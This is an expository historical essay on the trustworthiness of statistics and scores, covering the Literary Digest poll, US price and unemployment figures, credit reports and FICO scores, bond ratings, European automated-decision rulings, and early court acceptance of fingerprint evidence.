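The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people in telephone directories and on car registration lists, and got back nearly 2.4 million. In the final report of 31 October, reprinted by History Matters, the editors boasted that their figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". George Gallup, who had founded a polling institute the year before, surveyed about 50,000 people. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting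 the 1936 Presidential Election*, he also used a survey of 3,000 people to predict that the *Digest* poll would give Roosevelt 44%, and it gave Roosevelt 43% of the votes for the two main candidates. An encyclopedia article on *The Literary Digest* puts Gallup's final forecast of Roosevelt's share in the election at 55.7%.

| | *Literary Digest* | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| **People in the sample** | about 2.4 million | about 50,000 |
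| **Forecast for Roosevelt, all votes** | 41% | 55.7% |
| **Result for Roosevelt** | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| **Error, in percentage points** | about 20 | about 5 |

A random sample of 2.4 million people would almost certainly have had an error below 0.1 percentage points. The magazine had forecast that Landon would win 370 electoral votes. He won eight, and the magazine closed within two years.

The Literary Digest had seemed reliable because it had picked five winners correctly, but picking the winner is easy when one candidate is far ahead. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, compared its earlier forecasts with the votes in each state. In 1928 it had overestimated the Republican share in every state, but Herbert Hoover won so easily that the error did not matter. In 1932 the editors noticed that too few Democratic ballots were coming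 back from Massachusetts and Rhode Island, and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win both states despite their own figures. In 1936 they again thought their figures for Landon in those states were too high, but they still counted both for him, and Roosevelt won them.

Gallup's explanation for the *Literary Digest*'s wrong forecast in 1936, which textbooks repeated for decades, was that people with telephones and cars were richer and voted Republican. This explanation suited Gallup, who was selling a rival method. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it using a May 1937 Gallup survey that asked people how they had voted and whether they had received and returned a *Digest* ballot. In the survey data, adjusted to match the election result and national ownership figures, about 54% of people with a car, a telephone or both had voted for Roosevelt.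 Landon led only among those who owned both.

The uneven replies caused more of the error than the list did. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. Lusinchi estimates that 56.6% of the people on the magazine's list supported Roosevelt, but he got just 42.9% of the ballots they returned. The list therefore accounted for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error, and the replies for 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters sent their ballots back, compared with fewer than a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi suggests that opponents of the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme, were keener to register a protest.

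These estimates rest on only 764 people who remembered getting a ballot, and Lusinchi had to assume that those who did not reply needed the same statistical correction as those who did. An earlier analysis of the same survey by Peverill Squire blamed the list for 11 points and the missing replies for 7. But both researchers conclude that the *Digest* would have picked Roosevelt if everybody had answered. There is also some evidence from Chicago, where the magazine wrote to a third of all registered voters, with or without telephones. Only one in five replied, and most of those were Republicans.

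Gallup had not used probability sampling either. His interviewers filled quotas, such as a set number of women or people on low incomes, and chose whom to approach within each. His error of five points was also large, since a random sample of 50,000 would very rarely miss by more than half a point. In 1948 he wrongly forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, and statisticians blamed both the quotas and the decision to stop polling before the campaign ended. Many pollsters then moved towards random selection.

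Government statisticians were already using probability sampling. In 1942 the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed a probability sample of 1,300 city families, mainly to help the Treasury plan taxes and war bonds, and other agencies plan rationing and price controls. The Bureau also used the answers to check the weights in its cost-of-living index, which were based on a 1934–36 survey of more than 14,000 families. The small sample confirmed that the weights were still roughly right. But by then the unions were beginning to object to the index for other reasons.

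### The unions against the cost-of-living index

In 1942 the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime pay disputes, held general wage increases to 15% over January 1941 levels. The Bureau's index had risen by the same percentage by May 1942. The limit became known as the Little Steel formula, after the companies in the case where the board first applied it. Prices kept rising, and by June 1943 the index was 24% above its January 1941 level. *Isador Lubin*, a chapter of the Bureau's own centenary history, describes what followed.

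Unions had started collecting shop prices themselves in 1941, and some of their figures were much higher than the Bureau's. But in Detroit, a second union survey that followed the Bureau's methods produced nearly the same result as the Bureau. The people who ran that survey wanted a different answer, so their result was good evidence that the Bureau recorded prices honestly, though it did not show that the Bureau was pricing the right things.

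The labour secretary, Frances Perkins, asked the American Statistical Association to review the index. Its committee, under the economist Frederick Mills, reported in October 1943 that the index was trustworthy within its limits and that many complaints came from people using it for purposes it did not suit. This did not satisfy the unions. Time reports that an angry delegation of labour leaders went to the White House, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee of union and industry members. In January 1944 its two union members, George Meany and R. J. Thomas, claimed that the cost of living had risen by at least 43.5% since January 1941, compared with the 23.4% shown by the index.

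The chairman, William Davis, thought a 20-point gap was too large for the committee to judge without experts. In March he turned to three economists, Wesley Mitchell, Simon Kuznets and Margaret Reid. The Mitchell Committee examined the unions' reasons one at a time, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1945) sets out the Mitchell Committee's estimates beside those of the unions.

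| Reason the index was too low | Unions' estimate (points) | Mitchell Committee's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Foods and homes that the Bureau did not price had gone up more | 7.22 | 0.30 |
| Cheaper goods had disappeared from the shops | 3.62 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Shops held fewer sales | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| Shopkeepers under-reported their prices | 0.98 | 0.24–0.48 |
| Goods were of worse quality | 6.93 | 1.46–2.69 |
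| **Total** | **20.10** | **2.50–4.02** |

The unions were therefore right that each of these problems existed, but by the committee's estimate they had exaggerated the total at least fivefold. The economists admitted that some of their own figures were guesses, including those for quality, because nobody had a good way to account for a shirt that cost the same as before but wore out sooner.

An outsider should have given the second expert committee's agreement with the first less weight than it seems to deserve, because the people involved were not independent of each other or of the government. Reid had sat on the Mills Committee, Mills and Mitchell belonged to the same research institute, and both Kuznets and Reid were working for the government. The item-by-item figures were more persuasive than the committee's prestige, because the unions could dispute each line. Thomas called the result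 too low but accepted it as a minimum.

In his November 1944 report, Davis started with the index's 25.5% rise through that September. He added the committee's 3 to 4 points and another half a point for small cities, which brought the total rise to 29 to 30%.

After that, the argument was mostly about what the index should measure. The Bureau tracked the price of a fixed basket of goods. War workers had moved to crowded cities, paid for two homes and eaten out more, and the unions wanted these costs included in any index used to set wages. Davis replied that workers needed a fixed basket. If the index followed what families spent, it would fall in a slump when they had to spend less, and employers could say that the cost of living had fallen. The two sides wanted to measure different things, and neither was wrong about prices, but the name "cost-of-living index" suggested that one number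 could measure both.

The Bureau conceded this point and began to list in its monthly release what the index left out, including lower quality and forced changes in housing. In July 1945 it renamed the index the "Consumer's Price Index for Moderate Income Families in Large Cities", a change that Perkins had blocked while in office. After the war, the wage authorities allowed an extra 5 points for poor quality and missing goods, but the Bureau never added the adjustment to the index. Davis and the Mitchell Committee had both advised against doing so because an official index could not rest on guesses. The Little Steel formula also survived in February 1945.

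The quarrel did some damage to the Bureau's relations with the unions. In June 1944 Meany told the Bureau's annual conference with union researchers that the Bureau had "obsequiously acquiesced" in a policy of holding the index down. Perkins abolished the conference, and formal relations did not resume until 1947. Yet the unions came to rely on the index and tied the wages of millions of workers to it. When the Bureau proposed in 1974 to replace it with an index covering all city consumers, Meany was among those who defended the old one, and the Bureau published both.

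### Nixon and the unemployment figures

Unemployment figures could lose a president votes, and in 1971 Richard Nixon became convinced that the Bureau's staff were using them against him. *Four Commissioners*, a later chapter of the Bureau's history, records two disagreements that year between Harold Goldstein, who ran the Bureau's employment statistics, and the labour secretary, James Hodgson. When the unemployment rate for January fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, Goldstein called the fall "marginally significant" at the Bureau's regular press briefing, while Hodgson announced at the same time that it was of "great significance". When the rate fell again the next month, Hodgson called the news "heartening" and Goldstein called it "sort of mixed", because employment and working hours were also down.

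On 10 March Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman (1971), told the White House personnel chief, Fred Malek, that it was time to "completely rearrange" the Bureau and asked for a study of whether its key staff were compatible with the administration. Hodgson soon ended the press briefings. The Bureau's commissioner, Geoffrey Moore, had favoured ending them since 1969 because reporters' questions drew statisticians into talking about policy, but the timing made the decision look like a punishment.

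In July the Bureau reported that unemployment had dropped from 6.2% to 5.6%, but warned that its seasonal adjustment might have exaggerated the fall. This adjustment removes changes that recur every year, such as the influx of students looking for summer jobs. Nixon asked why the statisticians had not dismissed the earlier rises as aberrations too, according to a transcript by Hughes, Matthews and Selverstone (*Richard Nixon, Charles W. “Chuck” Colson, James D. Hodgson*). But the History News Network points out that Goldstein had also played down small rises. The warning proved correct when revised adjustments later cut the fall by half.

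Nixon's adviser Charles Colson recommended reorganising the Bureau to get Moore to resign and then "put in a politician". According to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Official Drew Up List on Jews*, White House memos referred to a "Jewish cabal" at the Bureau, and Malek reported on 27 July that 13 of its 35 top officials were Jewish. Within two months, Goldstein and another senior Jewish official, Peter Henle, had been moved to less visible jobs. Malek denied any involvement in the transfers, but Slate finds his denial hard to reconcile with a memo that came to light later.

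Congressional staff interviewed 65 people at the time and found no evidence of a conspiracy to politicise the statistics, but they did not have the White House memos, which reporters found in the archives years later. Even those memos concern the people who explained the figures, and do not show anyone altering the figures. After the 1972 election, Nixon asked all his appointees to offer their resignations. Moore, who had months left in his term, expected Nixon to refuse his, but Nixon accepted it. Moore's successor, Julius Shiskin, declined to offer his resignation when Gerald Ford became president in 1974.

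The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, tightened the rules for publishing statistics. From April 1972 agencies had to issue figures in writing, and political officials had to wait an hour before commenting. From October 1974 only the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers could see the figures early, to brief the president, and the labour secretary gave up advance access that year. These rules gave reporters time to read the statisticians' account before hearing a politician's. The one-hour wait was still in force half a century later, although Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) quotes officials who think it outdated because everyone else now comments within minutes. The rules did not protect the commissioner's job, and Donald Trump dismissed a later commissioner in 2025.

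### The United Nations principles of 1994

Communist governments had interfered with statistics far more directly. When the Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than Stalin had led the public to expect, he suppressed it, and the police arrested the officials in charge and shot several of them. After the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, their successors inherited statistical offices that few people believed. According to the United Nations (2004), these countries had to rebuild public trust in official figures, and their governments had to learn what such figures were for.

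European statisticians drafted ten principles in 1991, mainly with eastern Europe in mind. The UN Statistical Commission adopted them for the whole world in April 1994 as the *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The main principles also address failures in democracies.

| Principle | A past failure that it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Agencies make useful statistics available to everyone impartially | Governments kept population figures secret |
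| 2. Statisticians choose methods on professional grounds | Stalin suppressed the 1937 census, and Colson wanted a politician to run the Bureau |
| 3. Agencies explain their sources and methods | The name of the US cost-of-living index promised more than it measured |
| 4. Agencies may comment on misuse and wrong interpretation of statistics | The White House punished Goldstein for contradicting Hodgson |
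| 5. Agencies choose data sources for quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents | The *Literary Digest* relied on the size of its sample |
| 6. Agencies keep data on individuals confidential and use them only for statistics | The US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in 1943 |
| 7. The laws and rules for statistics are public | Officials could change who saw figures early, and who explained them, without announcing it |

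The last three principles concern coordination and common international definitions. They were useful in 1994 because planned economies had measured national output differently from market economies, which made the figures hard to compare.

The fourth principle was new, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. It allows statisticians to respond to what politicians say about their figures, whereas the American rule of 1972 only made politicians wait an hour before commenting. This helps only if statisticians can respond without losing their jobs, and the UN Commission has no power to punish a government that fires them. Argentina's government began manipulating its inflation figures in 2007, thirteen years after the Commission adopted the principles.

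## Credit reports and credit scores, 1841 to 2026

A credit report describes one person or business, unlike a census table, which names nobody and is open to anyone. For more than a century, the companies that sold credit reports kept them from the people and businesses they described. The companies needed lenders to believe the reports, but it mattered much less whether borrowers did, because borrowers could not choose who reported on them.

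### Tappan's Mercantile Agency

Early American merchants mostly sold on credit to people they knew. As trade spread inland, New York wholesalers received orders from shopkeepers they had never met. The wholesalers relied on letters of recommendation, which dishonest buyers could easily obtain. *The Good Consumer* (Lauer 2008) describes how Lewis Tappan, an abolitionist who sold silk in New York, lost heavily by trusting such letters and came close to bankruptcy in the panic of 1837. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency, which sold its subscribers reports on traders across the country.

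Tappan did not pay his reporters. Most were local lawyers, Abraham Lincoln among them, who wrote in exchange for debt-collection work from the agency. The agency had about 300 reporters in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s. They reported what the town thought of a trader, including whether he drank, worked hard, owned land or had rich relatives. Clerks in New York copied the reports into ledgers, using codes to hide the reporters' names. They read the entries aloud to subscribers, who could take away only their own notes.

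A local lawyer usually knew more about a shopkeeper than anyone in New York, but he might also hold a grudge, and subscribers had no way to tell. Some predictions were poor. In 1852 the agency reported no reason why Alfred Herrenschmidt, the son of a wealthy leather dealer, should not succeed. Within two years he had closed his business and reportedly fled to Strasbourg. Nobody at the time calculated an error rate, and a few such cases are not enough to estimate one. Merchants evidently found the reports better than letters of recommendation, since the agency grew from fewer than 50 subscribers in its first year to nearly 2,000 in 1851.

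Traders who found out about a bad report could sue for libel. John and Horace Beardsley, merchants in Norwalk, Ohio, sued in 1851 after a correspondent reported that John's wife was about to seek a divorce and that this would put the firm out of business. Tappan's successor, Benjamin Douglass, spent twenty days in jail for refusing to name the agency's correspondents in Norwalk. The jury awarded the Beardsleys $10,000.

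The law protected a confidential warning that one person gave another in good faith. In *Beardsley et al. v. Tappan* (1867), the Circuit Court, S.D. New York, refused to extend this protection to a business with some twenty clerks. The judge, Samuel Nelson, feared that extending it would place merchants under an "organized system of espionage and inquisition", though he admitted that refusing might restrict reasonable enquiries about customers. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1870 because the jury had heard inadmissible evidence about the divorce. Meanwhile, the agency had won a suit by Waterman Ormsby, an engraver whom a report had called a counterfeiter. The court in that case held that the agency had acted without malice and had told only a subscriber, in confidence. Other courts came to accept this defence over the following decades.

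The defence encouraged secrecy because an agency was safer from lawsuits if it showed a report to fewer people. But the trader described in the report was then less likely to find out about a mistake.

Competition pushed the agencies to publish ratings. In 1857 a rival, John Bradstreet, published a book that reduced about 17,000 reports to ratings. Tappan's old agency, by then run by Robert Graham Dun, published its own in 1859, with a lock on the cover. From 1864 Dun's book gave each firm one mark for its capital and another for its general credit, which took in character and ability. Dun told his New York office to keep the credit mark close to the capital mark, so the two were not separate judgements and a reader learned little from their agreement. By 1886 the book rated a million firms and individuals. In 1900 an association of credit managers surveyed reports from Dun and Bradstreet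 and found that nearly 60% had no financial statement or contained information more than a year old. The two firms merged in 1933 as Dun & Bradstreet.

### Consumer bureaus and the law of 1970

Shops that sold to households on credit also needed to know whom to trust. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) recounts that in the 1870s and 1880s, merchants began to share lists of customers who paid late or not at all. Lauer notes that the consumer bureaus that grew out of these lists relied more on shops' ledgers than on informants. A ledger is better evidence than a lawyer's opinion because it records what a customer paid.

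But the bureaus kept collecting opinions. Martha Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) lists newspapers, court records and neighbourhood gossip among their sources. By the 1960s the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, which worked mainly for insurers and employers, had files on tens of millions of people. Its investigators asked neighbours about a person's drinking, housekeeping and sex life. People had no general right to see these files, so someone who lost a job or a loan because a bureau had confused them with someone of the same name might never find out why.

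Congress held hearings on such cases from 1968 and passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. The Act let people learn what was in their files and dispute it, and required bureaus to delete anything they could not verify. Bureaus also had to remove most negative information after seven years, and a lender who refused someone because of a report had to name the bureau that supplied it. In exchange, Congress barred most libel suits over information that people discovered through the Act, unless the bureau had acted with malice. Congress thus largely replaced the lawsuit with a right of correction, meaning a working way for affected people to see, dispute and change a source's information. This right was weak at first because bureaus had to tell people the substance of their files but did not have to give them copies.

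### How a scorecard works

Even with an accurate file, a lender had to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay. In 1941 the economist David Durand published the first known statistical study of this question, which compared about 7,200 good and bad instalment loans from 37 lenders. His suggested formula gave an applicant 0.40 points for being a woman and 0.45 for having a bank account, and the pass mark was 1.25. Poon thinks it is unclear whether the study influenced any lender.

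The companies that did use scoring mostly bought it from Fair, Isaac & Company, which William Fair and Earl Isaac founded in California in 1956. The two men wrote to fifty large lenders and got one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St Louis, to which they delivered their first scorecards in 1958. A scorecard was a printed card that listed questions about the applicant and the points for each answer. A clerk in a small-town loan office added up the points and compared the total with a cutoff that managers had chosen.

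To work out the points, Fair, Isaac's analysts photographed a sample of the lender's old files. From each file they took the applicant's original answers and the outcome of the loan. The lender had to define a bad loan, which could mean one missed payment or three months without any. Women working at home then converted the handwritten records into numerical codes for a few cents a file.

Suppose the sample contains 3,000 good loans and 100 bad ones, so the odds of repayment are 30 to 1. The analysts split the sample by whether the borrower owned a home.

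| | Good loans | Bad loans | Odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners** | 1,800 | 40 | 45 to 1 |
| **Renters** | 1,200 | 60 | 20 to 1 |
| **All borrowers** | 3,000 | 100 | 30 to 1 |

Owning a home multiplies the odds by 1.5. Poon reports that clerks could add up points in the shop but found multiplication harder. Logarithms solve this, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. The score is therefore a straight-line function of the logarithm of the odds:

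score = *A* + *B* × ln(odds)

The lender can choose any scale. Suppose 600 points means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points doubles the odds. Doubling the odds adds *B* × ln 2 to the score, so *B* = 20 / ln 2, or about 28.85. Putting 600 points and odds of 30 into the formula gives *A* = 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. Homeowners, whose odds are 45 to 1, score 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 45, or about 612. Renters, whose odds are 20 to 1, score about 588. The card can therefore start at 600 and add 12 points for homeowners or subtract 12 for renters.

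On this scale, about 63 in 1,000 borrowers with a score of 580 will default, compared with 32 at 600, 22 at 612 and 16 at 620. A lender cannot tell from a score of 612 whether a particular applicant will be one of the 22.

A real card has perhaps a dozen questions, and the analysts fit the points for all of them together. Homeowners are more likely than renters to have a bank account, so working out the points for those two questions separately would count some of the same evidence twice.

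The card had mechanical objectivity, since any clerk who filled it in correctly got the same total. It was also based on a track record, which Tappan's correspondents never had. But the record covered only people the company had already lent money to. Refused applicants could not show that the refusal was a mistake, because nobody found out whether they would have repaid.

### How lenders and the law made scores hard to avoid

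The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and a 1976 amendment added race, religion, age and other grounds. The regulations made an exception that favoured scorecards: a lender could use an applicant's age to predict repayment, but only within an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit system, and only if age did not count against older people. The lender had to build such a system from a sample of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, use accepted statistical methods, and retest it periodically, so a loan officer's judgement did not qualify. According to the sociologist Donncha Marron, whom Poon cites, legislators accepted scoring as a way to eliminate subjective discrimination.

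The test is whether a system predicts repayment, which is a reasonable way to judge whether it deserves authority. But Congress also outlawed factors it thought unfair, however well they predicted repayment, including Durand's points for women.

Until the 1980s most lenders had their own scorecards, so one company could rate a person a good risk and another could rate the same person a bad one. In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced a general score, calculated from a credit bureau's files, which became known as the FICO score. By 1991 all three national bureaus supplied a version, though they had been reluctant to. Poon describes how Fair, Isaac first sold the idea to the biggest banks and card companies, which then told the bureaus to provide it. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of the contract, its clients threatened to leave.

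Each bureau held different data, so Fair, Isaac had to build three models. It scaled them so that the same number meant the same risk at every bureau, which let lenders treat the scores as interchangeable. Poon argues that this made a score, which had been one lender's estimate based on its own past customers, look like a fact about the person.

Credit scores spread to mortgages in 1995. Most US mortgage lenders hoped to sell their loans to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae, two companies that Congress had set up to buy them. Freddie Mac needed a measure of credit history that mortgage brokers could not tamper with, because some had been "correcting" their clients' reports to get loans through. In July it asked lenders to add credit bureau scores to their usual reviews and to examine applicants with low scores most carefully, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit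 Scoring*. It used a FICO score of 660 as the benchmark for a sound borrower. In its data, borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

Fannie Mae adopted the same mark in October. People in the industry said it had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie Mac had turned down. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* concluded that lenders, too, had no real alternative to using scores.

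The public had almost no part in giving the FICO score its authority. Many home buyers first heard of the score when a broker blamed it for a refusal. Consumer groups then campaigned for disclosure, in 2000 California passed a law requiring it, and in 2001 Fair, Isaac began selling people their own scores. By then lenders had been using the score to decide mortgage applications for six years. Its authority was at least partly deserved, because Freddie Mac had good evidence that the score predicted foreclosure.

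### Accuracy, group differences and errors

In 2003 Congress ordered two studies, one of how scores affected different groups and one of mistakes in credit reports.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) covers the first. The Board's economists took a random sample of 301,536 anonymous credit files from June 2003 and checked them again in December 2004 to see who had fallen seriously behind on payments. Credit files do not record race, so the economists obtained it by matching the files to Social Security records. They tested two commercial scores and built one of their own, which let them remove individual factors and see what changed.

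Low scores strongly predicted missed payments in every group, but the groups' average scores differed widely. The averages below are for one of the commercial scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 that shows a person's rank in the population.

| Group | Average rank |
|---|---|
| **Asian** | 54.8 |
| **Non-Hispanic white** | 54.0 |
| **Hispanic** | 38.2 |
| **Black** | 25.6 |

Black borrowers fell behind somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same score, so the scores did not underestimate how likely they were to repay. Recent immigrants did repay better than their scores predicted, because their short credit histories made them look like young people, who tend to pay late more often. KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007) reports the overall conclusion that the models were not biased against any demographic group.

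"Not biased" here means only that the scores did not systematically underestimate a group's repayment, apart from cases like that of the immigrants. The gap could still be unfair. Discrimination in jobs and housing leaves people with less money, which makes late payments more likely, and an accurate score carries that disadvantage into the next loan. A low score can also be partly self-fulfilling, because it raises the interest rate and makes the loan harder to repay. The study could establish how well scores predicted repayment, but whether lenders should use them despite the gap is partly a question of values.

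Scores can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for a person whose file contains someone else's debts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked for such mistakes in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three bureaus with a trained helper and disputed any mistakes that might matter. The FTC had FICO rescore the reports that contained possible errors, then compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

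| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Got a bureau to change at least one report | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan | 5% |

The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, emphasises the 5%, while critics usually quote one of the larger figures. The 26% includes people who were wrong about the error, so the 5% is the better measure of serious harm. About 200 million Americans had credit files, so 5% is still about 10 million people.

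Even so, the study probably missed many errors. People have little reason to dispute a mistake that helps them, such as a missing debt, so the results do not show how often reports were too favourable. The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, and did not decide independently who was right. A bureau may delete a correct entry just because the lender did not reply in time. The participants also had a helper, unlike most people who try to correct their files.

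### Why people object when scores set insurance prices

In the 1990s American car insurers began using credit histories to set premiums, because people with poor credit made more claims. An FTC study of July 2007 confirmed that these insurance scores predicted claims. It also found that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average and so probably paid relatively more, according to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*. One commissioner dissented, partly because insurers had volunteered the data.

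Many state politicians and regulators objected to insurers using credit scores to set prices, even when they accepted that the scores predicted claims. Kiviat studied their arguments in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Insurers held that a factor was fair if it predicted claims. The policymakers wanted to know why it predicted them, and whether the people who paid more had done anything to deserve it. Some proposed exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", so that an insurer could not charge more to a driver whose credit had suffered after the death of a spouse or child. The Society Pages, which summarises the research, stresses that policymakers objected when a score penalised people who, in their view, had not behaved badly, and not because the scores were mysterious.

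Ordinary Americans seem to reason in much the same way. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat asked a nationally representative sample how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use different kinds of data, from credit scores to web browsing. Respondents judged some kinds much fairer than others, even though she had told them that all the data predicted claims or defaults. Their written answers show that they cared whether the data was logically related to the outcome, and whether a category grouped morally different people together.

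Insurers reply, reasonably, that if they ignore a real difference in claims, drivers who make fewer claims pay for those who make more. But a better track record will not persuade someone who accepts the prediction and thinks it is wrong to charge a widow more because of it. Explaining the formula might even make matters worse by showing people which factors to object to.

### Bond ratings and the crash of 2008

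Companies and governments have credit ratings too, and after 1975 regulators required many investors to use them whether or not they believed them. John Moody began rating American railway bonds in 1909, in a manual he sold to investors. In 1936 a federal regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the ratings came from Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch, the three agencies it recognised.

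The agencies' incentives had also changed. From about 1970 they charged the organisations that issued bonds instead of the investors who relied on the ratings. An issuer could ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous. An agency with a poor record would still have customers, because regulations required its ratings.

In the 2000s banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. They divided each bundle into layers, and investors in the top layer were the last to lose money. Suppose a bundle contains 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the top layer loses money only if more than 200 fail. If the failures are independent, about 50 loans will fail, give or take 7, and the top layer is almost perfectly safe. But if house prices fall everywhere and raise each loan's chance of failing to 25%, about 250 will fail. The rating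 agencies badly underestimated how likely borrowers across the country were to default together.

Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. A commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Rating agencies had a much better record on ordinary company bonds, and investors had assumed that their ratings of mortgage securities, a newer and more complicated product, would be as reliable.

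FICO scores also became a less reliable guide to the odds. Poon reprints the company's own chart showing that borrowers with the same score were more likely to default in 2007 than in 2005. A lower score still meant a higher risk, but the formula for converting scores into odds was out of date. On the scale in the example above, a score of 600 might by 2007 have meant odds of 20 to 1.

In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. The same three companies still dominate the market.

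### The SCHUFA ruling of 2023

European law gives people more protection against automated decisions than US law does. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a decision that seriously affects someone can rely solely on automated processing only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Credit agencies thought the rule did not apply to them, because they only produced scores and left the decisions to the banks.

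A German woman, known in court as OQ, challenged this after a bank refused her a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but said the weights of the factors were a trade secret. The regional data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, so she sued.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR for the first time (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer or end a contract. The agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Without the ruling, people would have had nobody to ask about their scores, because the bank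 did not know the formula and the agency denied having decided anything.

The court did not say exactly how much weight a bank must give a score to "draw strongly" on it, so the ruling may not cover a bank whose staff read each file and sometimes overrule the score. It also left the German court to decide whether a national exemption covered SCHUFA's scores.

In February 2025 the same court considered what an explanation must contain. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian customer from getting a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The company that ran the check is now part of Dun & Bradstreet, the successor to Tappan's agency. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information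 to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

### Competition between mortgage scores, 2025–26

The United States has tried to weaken FICO's hold on the market. A 2018 law required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to set up a process for approving new scores. In 2022 it approved two, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, both of which can include rent payments. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency announced in July 2025 that lenders could choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the older "Classic" FICO score. A limited rollout began in April 2026, and all approved lenders gained the choice on 9 September. FICO 10T is still not available for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

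Lenders responded quickly. By early October the three largest offered VantageScore (Finkelstein, *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*, 2026). In September, 37% of applications through Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore (Bolivar, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, 2026), though some of the lenders that submitted them may still have relied on the FICO score.

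The three credit bureaus own VantageScore and supply the data for both scores, so it is not a fully independent competitor. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, has also attacked the bureaus as "cartel-like". Their trade group replies that they operate legally and that checking all three bureaus' reports protects the mortgage industry, according to Sinnock (2026), in *Pulte*.

Letting lenders choose which score to use for each loan creates a risk similar to the one with bond ratings. Suppose two equally good models use the same scale, and each typically misses a borrower's true score by 20 points in either direction. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, a lender who always picks the higher score will overstate the true score by about 11 points on average. On the scale in the worked example, that makes the odds of repayment look almost one and a half times as good as they are.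 Real models that use the same files will share many errors, so the effect should be smaller.

Investors who suspected this would demand a higher return, which could make mortgages more expensive. The Korea Daily's *Mortgage Credit Scoring* (2026) also warns that competition between scores may raise borrowing costs. FHFA says it will take steps to limit the risks as needed, and on 30 September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned the fees they charge under the two models.

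Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T scores for tens of millions of past loans, some going back to 2013, so investors and anyone else can compare the scores with what happened to the borrowers. Tappan's subscribers had no such record. But lenders made those loans when they had to use Classic FICO, so the data cannot show how far scores will rise now that lenders can choose which score to use.

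## How courts decide whether to admit new kinds of evidence, 1911 to 2026

Judges who let a jury hear a new kind of evidence usually have to give their reasons in public, and the losing side can challenge those reasons on appeal. A bank, by contrast, can adopt credit scores, which are machine judgements with legal effects, without telling the public why it believes them. In the United States, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides how much to believe it.

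### Fingerprints in *People v. Jennings*

In September 1910 a burglar killed Clarence Hiller in his Chicago home and left four fingerprints in fresh paint on a railing. The police matched them to Thomas Jennings, who was on parole, and four experts testified against him. No American appeal court had ruled on fingerprint evidence before. In *People v. Jennings* (1911), the Supreme Court of Illinois accepted it, noting that British courts already accepted it and that standard reference works, including the new eleventh edition of *Britannica*, called the method reliable. The state hanged Jennings two months later.

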